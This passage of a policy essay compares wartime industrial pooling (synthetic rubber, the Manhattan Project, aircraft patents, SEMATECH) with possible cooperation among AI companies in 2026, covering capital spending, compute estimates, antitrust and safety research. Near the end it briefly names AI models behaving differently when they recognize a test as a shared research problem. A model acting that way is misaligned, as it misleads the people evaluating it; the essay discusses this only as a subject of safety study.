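Nine conditions that can each be present or absent make 512 possible combinations. The three wartime programs, together with penicillin and SEMATECH, show at most five of them. Many different explanations would fit so few cases. The conditions also tended to occur together, because a war brings a visible threat, a government with money to spend and officials willing to relax the usual rules.

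These programs are famous partly because they produced something important, so they may give too favorable a picture of pooling. The same conditions may have been just as common in failures that few people remember. In *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, Gross and Sampat list finding failed crisis programs as work that researchers still have to do. The rubber companies' unsuccessful talks of 1940 help a little as a comparison, but historians know so much about them mainly because the later program became important.

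Gross and Sampat (2020), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, note that people looking for a wartime model often choose the Manhattan Project over the OSRD, which managed dozens of other programs. They think parts of the OSRD's approach remain useful but warn against generalizing too far from World War II. GAO similarly concluded that it was uncertain whether other industries could repeat SEMATECH's results.

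Comparing different periods of one program avoids some of these problems, because the companies and the product stay the same. The change in the rubber companies' behavior after Pearl Harbor is therefore more informative than any comparison between rubber and airplanes. But the companies gained a wartime enemy, an urgent customer and legal clearance within two weeks in December 1941, so we cannot separate their effects.

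## Whether those conditions hold for AI companies

None of the nine conditions fully holds for AI companies in late 2026. One of them, state payment for plants, matters much less than it did in wartime because private investors are already supplying the money.

### Threat, customer and product

In December 1941 the rubber companies faced one enemy and one shortage, but the AI companies and the government disagree about what the danger is. The Trump administration worries mainly about China, while the company leaders who asked for a slowdown in September worried about the AI systems themselves. There has also been no shock like the loss of 97 percent of the natural rubber supply. In early 2026, *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, a former member of a frontier lab's technical staff, put the American lead over Chinese developers at about seven months. The United States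 could lose such a lead gradually, without a single event that pushes rivals into an agreement.

People can unite against a threat even if it is not real. The Americans feared a German atomic bomb, but Hitler had decided against a crash program in June 1942, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). His advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. General Groves recruited DuPont that autumn without knowing this. Fear of China could likewise unite the AI companies, but if that fear is exaggerated, it could also keep them racing after the reason to race has gone.

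The government is a far less important customer than it was in wartime, when it bought all the GR-S and all the bomb material. Government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). That share would probably be higher if Trump had not told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models. But the Pentagon contract it lost was worth only $200 million, and Fortune (2026) reported at the time that the company expected at least $18 billion in revenue for the year. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), so $200 million is a little over a day's revenue.

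Other companies depend more on the government. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, told investors that good relations with federal agencies were critical to its business, though much of that dependence probably comes from its rockets and satellites. The Pentagon also depends on its suppliers. Anthropic's models were the first on its classified networks, and *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) cites reports that the Pentagon was still struggling to remove them from critical systems.

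AI companies have no dominant buyer, so they compete for the same commercial customers, and one that helps a rival can lose sales. The makers of GR-S did not face this risk during the war.

AI companies also lack a known product like the one the rubber companies had after agreeing on a recipe in March 1942. jhallard's essay describes frontier development as work without a formula, in which a training run can succeed or disappoint for reasons nobody understands at first. Companies have built their models differently, so an improvement at one may not work at another. The bomb contractors managed without a known product, but they had a fixed goal, while AI developers keep changing theirs as research advances and competitors release new models.

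### Private money on a wartime scale

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), a study for the research group Epoch AI, converts the peak spending of earlier national projects into equivalent shares of today's economy. The table compares these figures with the capital spending of five technology companies, reported in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The last two percentages assume an economy of about $30.5 trillion, the size implied by the Epoch figures.

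| Spending in one year | Amount in today's economy | Share of US national output |
|---|---|---|
| **Manhattan Project at its peak** | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| **NASA at the peak of the Apollo program** | $244 billion | 0.8% |
| **Amazon in 2026** | $220 billion | 0.7% |
| **Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX in 2026** | Up to $828 billion | 2.7% |

The five companies are therefore spending almost seven times as much, relative to the economy, as the Manhattan Project did in its peak year. Some of the money goes to data centers abroad, warehouses and rockets. But even if only half of it paid for AI in the United States, that would be more than three times the Manhattan Project's share of the economy. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) puts third-quarter spending by the four companies other than SpaceX at more than $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

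Investors expect AI data centers to earn money in peacetime, so the companies have built them without waiting for the government to pay. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, more than the equivalent of $122 billion that the bomb project spent in its most expensive year.

AI companies do not need government support now, but they might want it if investors withdrew, and the government could demand cooperation in return. Anthropic had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, about six times its cash. Four of the five large spenders put more into buildings and equipment in the third quarter than their operations brought in, and falling technology stocks could make it harder for them to raise the rest.

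### What a national project could build

Berg and Ho asked how large a model the United States could train if the government combined the private companies' computing capacity and spent as much, relative to the economy, as it had on earlier national projects. They measured training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. They reached their estimate in two ways:

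- **From a budget.** They assumed $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 percent going to hardware and chips improving by 30 percent per dollar each year. Running those chips for 100 days at 40 percent of their rated speed would give about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.
- **From chip sales.** They projected how many chips American companies would own by the end of 2027 and put them all into one project. That would be equivalent to about 27 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days.

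They estimated that the project could do a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, using around 10,000 times the compute that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. They thought the government could secure that much power by using the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first.

Berg and Ho's estimate is most useful for separating the effect of pooling from the effect of money. They expect the project to put the country about two years ahead of the existing trend. About one of those years would come from combining the companies' computing capacity, which would give the largest project four to five times as much as it would otherwise have. Since the five companies now spend more than three times the annual budget that Berg and Ho assumed, public money would probably add less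 than they expected in 2025, and the government would contribute mainly by combining the computing capacity the companies have already bought.

The estimate covers only physical limits. Berg and Ho assumed political support and investment would be available, and they warned that developers need time for trial runs before such a large increase. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, might persuade the companies to merge their work but also cut off the hardware they need for it. The rubber program began in a similar position, because the emergency that united the companies also cut off their raw material.

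### Legal pressure and legal protection

The government has shown that it can hurt an AI company. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), export restrictions in June led Anthropic to disable two models for all its customers, and the company warned investors that this could happen again. In September, senators were also drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

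These powers can stop a company from selling a model, but they cannot easily make it share one. The 1917 threat to take the Wright patent worked because the other manufacturers needed the patent itself, which had six years left to run. By jhallard's estimate, a model the government obtained by force would fall behind the best commercial models within about three months. To keep up, the government would need the cooperation of the people who make the next model.

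The essay describes an imaginary dispute in which the government forces Anthropic to retrain a model. A few senior researchers leave, the rest work more slowly, investors and customers lose confidence, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier. This scenario assumes that unhappy researchers have somewhere better to go. But Meta's experience suggests that the underlying problem is real. Meta hired leading researchers from its rivals with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and still had not caught up by early 2026.

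Staff may lose some of this power as AI takes over more of the work. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the leading companies' code. If a few executives and automated systems could do what now takes hundreds of researchers, the government could control a frontier company more easily, much as it can an ordinary defense contractor.

Antitrust protection is available in principle but unsettled. Even without the exemption proposed in July or an agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the cooperative research statute and review letters give AI companies more legal help than the aircraft makers had when they signed their agreement in 1917, though the aircraft makers were agreeing to build more.

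### What a patent license would leave out

Patents were the main obstacle in 1917, but they matter much less between AI companies. Researchers publish many basic methods, and the most valuable assets are those a company keeps to itself. The 1917 license was a promise not to sue, which helps only if the other company already has everything else it needs.

| Asset | Would a promise not to sue be enough? | What a rival would still need |
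|---|---|---|
| **Patented method** | Usually | Engineers who can apply it |
| **Model weights** | No | A copy of the file and the computing capacity to run it |
| **Computing capacity** | No | Time on the owner's machines |
| **Unpublished methods** | No | Documents and help adapting them to a different model |
| **Tacit knowledge** | No | The people who have it |
| **Permission to train on another model's answers** | Yes | A large number of answers and its own training system |

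The closest equivalent to the aircraft license is permission to distill another company's models, meaning to train on their answers. A company could grant this by agreeing not to object. But after spending 2026 trying to stop Chinese developers from distilling their models, American companies would probably be reluctant to let one another do it.

For sharing model weights, a better precedent is the 1917 clause that required a designer to supply full drawings when another company built its airplane. The wartime penicillin program is closer still, because companies in it received productive strains of mold that they could grow themselves, much as a company with enough chips can run a copied model. But a company would not learn how to develop a better strain or model just by receiving one.

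Tacit knowledge already moves between AI companies, because California does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Hiring from competitors gives a company some of the expertise that Kellex got by recruiting specialists for the bomb project. This mobility also makes formal pooling less attractive, since an employer that lends out its best researchers may lose them.

AI companies have no patent dispute to settle, so the condition of a settled price would instead require them to agree on what access to weights, chips or researchers is worth. That would be harder than agreeing on $200 per airplane, because the value of each company's contribution would change with every new model.

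### Overlapping work and no agreed end

The frontier AI companies mostly do the same work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each train general-purpose models and sell them to similar customers, so the work does not divide naturally the way it did between DuPont's plutonium plant and Union Carbide's uranium plant. Chipmakers, cloud providers and AI developers do complementary work, but they already cooperate through ordinary contracts, so the missing cooperation is among the developers.

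A promised end would be easier to arrange. A section 708 agreement lapses after five years unless officials renew it, whereas the aircraft pool lasted until the government sued. But five years is a long time in AI, and a company could be leading when it joins and far behind when it leaves, or the reverse. Members would probably want a shorter term or a right to withdraw. The aircraft makers let members withdraw, but a departing member's patents stayed in the pool. AI companies could apply the same rule to research results but not to researchers.

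### More output or less

Some AI proposals, such as a national project to reach AGI before China, aim to produce more output sooner, as the wartime arrangements did. Others, including the September call for a slowdown, would limit or delay output, which makes them harder to defend under antitrust law.

Law360 reports that the companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks instead. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether an exemption is needed. One answer it offered them was that none is, because existing principles are enough to identify genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation.

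The wartime record is little help to supporters of an agreed delay, since none of the three programs tried one. The nearest case is DuPont's decision to add spare channels to its first reactor at Hanford, which delayed the work by about a week. DuPont could accept that delay because the Army paid for it and no competitor was waiting to take the order. An AI company that delays a model can lose customers within weeks. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve recursive self-improvement. A single buyer would therefore help AI companies delay at least as much as it helped the wartime firms produce.

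Safety cooperation does not always reduce output. If companies share a way of detecting a dangerous flaw, each may be able to release its next model sooner. Such an agreement is much closer in purpose to the wartime exchanges than one that reduces output, and it should be easier to defend in court.

### The dispute over the Manhattan Project comparison

Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Critics object to the comparison for different reasons, some of which are directly relevant to pooling.

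The most basic difference is that private companies created AI. Daniel Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, points out in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024) that the main participants, investments and intellectual property are all private. The historian Adam Tooze makes a similar argument in *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* ("No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project", Caixin, 2026). He traces AI to the commercial world of search engines and advertising, and thinks the comparison makes the present danger look cleaner than it is. An AI project would have to take over work that companies already do for profit, whereas the government could give DuPont a task in 1942 that was no company's existing business.

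*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) examines nuclear comparisons more generally. Gibbons accepts that they draw attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person, whether a president with nuclear weapons or the head of an AI company. But a president orders a weapon's use directly, whereas a released AI model can cause harm later when people misuse it. She concludes that the government needs time to deal with the risks, which is hard to reconcile with a race to build the technology first.

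Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, support a large national program but think the bomb project is the wrong model. Because AI has many uses, unlike the bomb, they argue that a country gains most by spreading it through the economy. They expect secret military development to destroy public trust in AI, as they think the link to weapons destroyed trust in nuclear power. They also fear starting a construction race that China might win, because it has been adding power capacity much faster than the United States. They prefer the model of the Apollo program, which was public and civilian. They would spend on education, safety research, shared data and energy as well as on AGI itself.

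Their argument about secrecy also applies strongly to pooling. The Army could keep contractors from learning about one another's work because each had a separate task. AI developers trying to combine their methods would have to share a great deal with one another. Apollo is not a much better precedent for such sharing, though, since NASA was also a single customer with many contractors.

Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that an economy discovers which ideas work through competition, and that officials who own or direct AI companies would choose technologies for political reasons. He extends this argument to partial ownership, which some officials had reportedly discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic. The rubber program's weak record on invention supports his argument. The bomb project is a partial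 counterexample, since the Army directed everything and still got new technology, but it did so by paying for several competing methods.

The best argument for the comparison is physical scale. jhallard, though skeptical of government control, notes that AI companies increasingly resemble heavy industry, with land, turbines and huge data centers. Governments have long experience of prioritizing access to such resources. The Manhattan Project had a top priority rating for materials, and Berg and Ho expect a national AI project to use similar powers to get electricity. By their figures, combining computing capacity could also have a large effect, whether or not it would be wise.

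This makes the bomb project a reasonable precedent for building quickly at public expense, though not for merging competitors.

### Sharing threat and safety information

The easiest information to pool would be warnings, such as accident reports, newly discovered flaws and lists of fraudulent accounts. The closest precedent is the first stage of the penicillin program, when companies reported to a government committee and controlled what the committee passed on. Under a similar arrangement, an AI company could take part without first trusting its competitors.

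The companies already face some of the same threats, such as distillation. They would not need to divide any work, build a plant or agree on a common recipe. User records can be commercially valuable because companies train new models on them, but coded prompts and account details would reveal much less than full conversations.

The missing condition is clear antitrust protection, which the government could supply more easily than the others. An approved agreement or a narrow law would test the companies' claim that legal risk keeps them from sharing. If they still did not share, competition would be the more likely reason.

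The rubber agreements put newcomers at a disadvantage. To avoid this, an AI exchange could require members to report certain incidents automatically and pass the warnings on to smaller developers.

### Joint safety research

SEMATECH, whose members remained competitors, is the closest precedent for joint work on testing and controlling AI systems. Its annual budget of about $200 million equals roughly two hours of the five technology companies' capital spending in 2026, or perhaps four hours after adjusting for inflation, so money would not be the obstacle.

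Flamm and Wang's model suggests that having few members could be an obstacle to pooling research. If five frontier developers split the cost equally, each gains only if a dollar of joint research is worth more to it than 20 cents of its own research. For SEMATECH's 14 members, the threshold was about 7 cents. The developers should therefore choose problems that matter to all of them, such as how to tell whether an AI model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

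The condition AI companies do not meet is a known product. A safety method developed for one model may not suit another, and researchers may have to reveal how a model works to study it properly. Safety also cannot always be separated from ability. In jhallard's imaginary dispute, Anthropic argues that nobody fully understands how a model's alignment and its intelligence are related. A company that shared its best safety research might also show rivals how to make a more useful model.

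SEMATECH's members dealt with a similar problem by moving money from joint manufacturing research to their shared suppliers. AI companies could likewise pay for better tests, secure testing facilities and independent assessors without showing one another their training methods. This would be more likely to last than a joint laboratory, though less ambitious.

An AI agreement should not copy the rubber program's research contracts, which gave companies little to gain from a discovery. AI companies sell their own models and could profit from safer ones, so they have more reason to contribute than the rubber companies did, as long as the agreement lets them keep the commercial benefit.

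### One merged development project

The rubber program is a closer precedent for a single effort to build the most capable AI than the bomb project is, because the rubber program's members were rivals working on the same product.

The condition most clearly missing for AI is a single buyer. Replacing Anthropic's revenue alone, at its third-quarter rate, would cost the government about $67 billion a year, more than half the present-day equivalent of the Manhattan Project's peak annual spending. If the government instead let the companies keep selling to the public, they would still have a reason to withhold their best methods from the joint project.

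A merged project would also lack a known product and tasks that fit together, and the government has no good way to force researchers to take part. Even getting consent from those who control the companies would be complicated. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders will hold 50.1 percent of the vote on most shareholder matters after it sells shares to the public, while a trust can choose most of the board. The company's legal purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, might allow it to join a safer common project, but the founders and the trustees would have to be convinced that the project was safer.

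The potential gain is larger than in the other two versions. The leading project would have several times as much computing capacity, and companies that no longer raced one another could spend more time on safety. This version would also concentrate control of the technology in one organization and end the competition that has produced most of the recent progress. If the chosen approach were wrong, there would be no American rival to show it.
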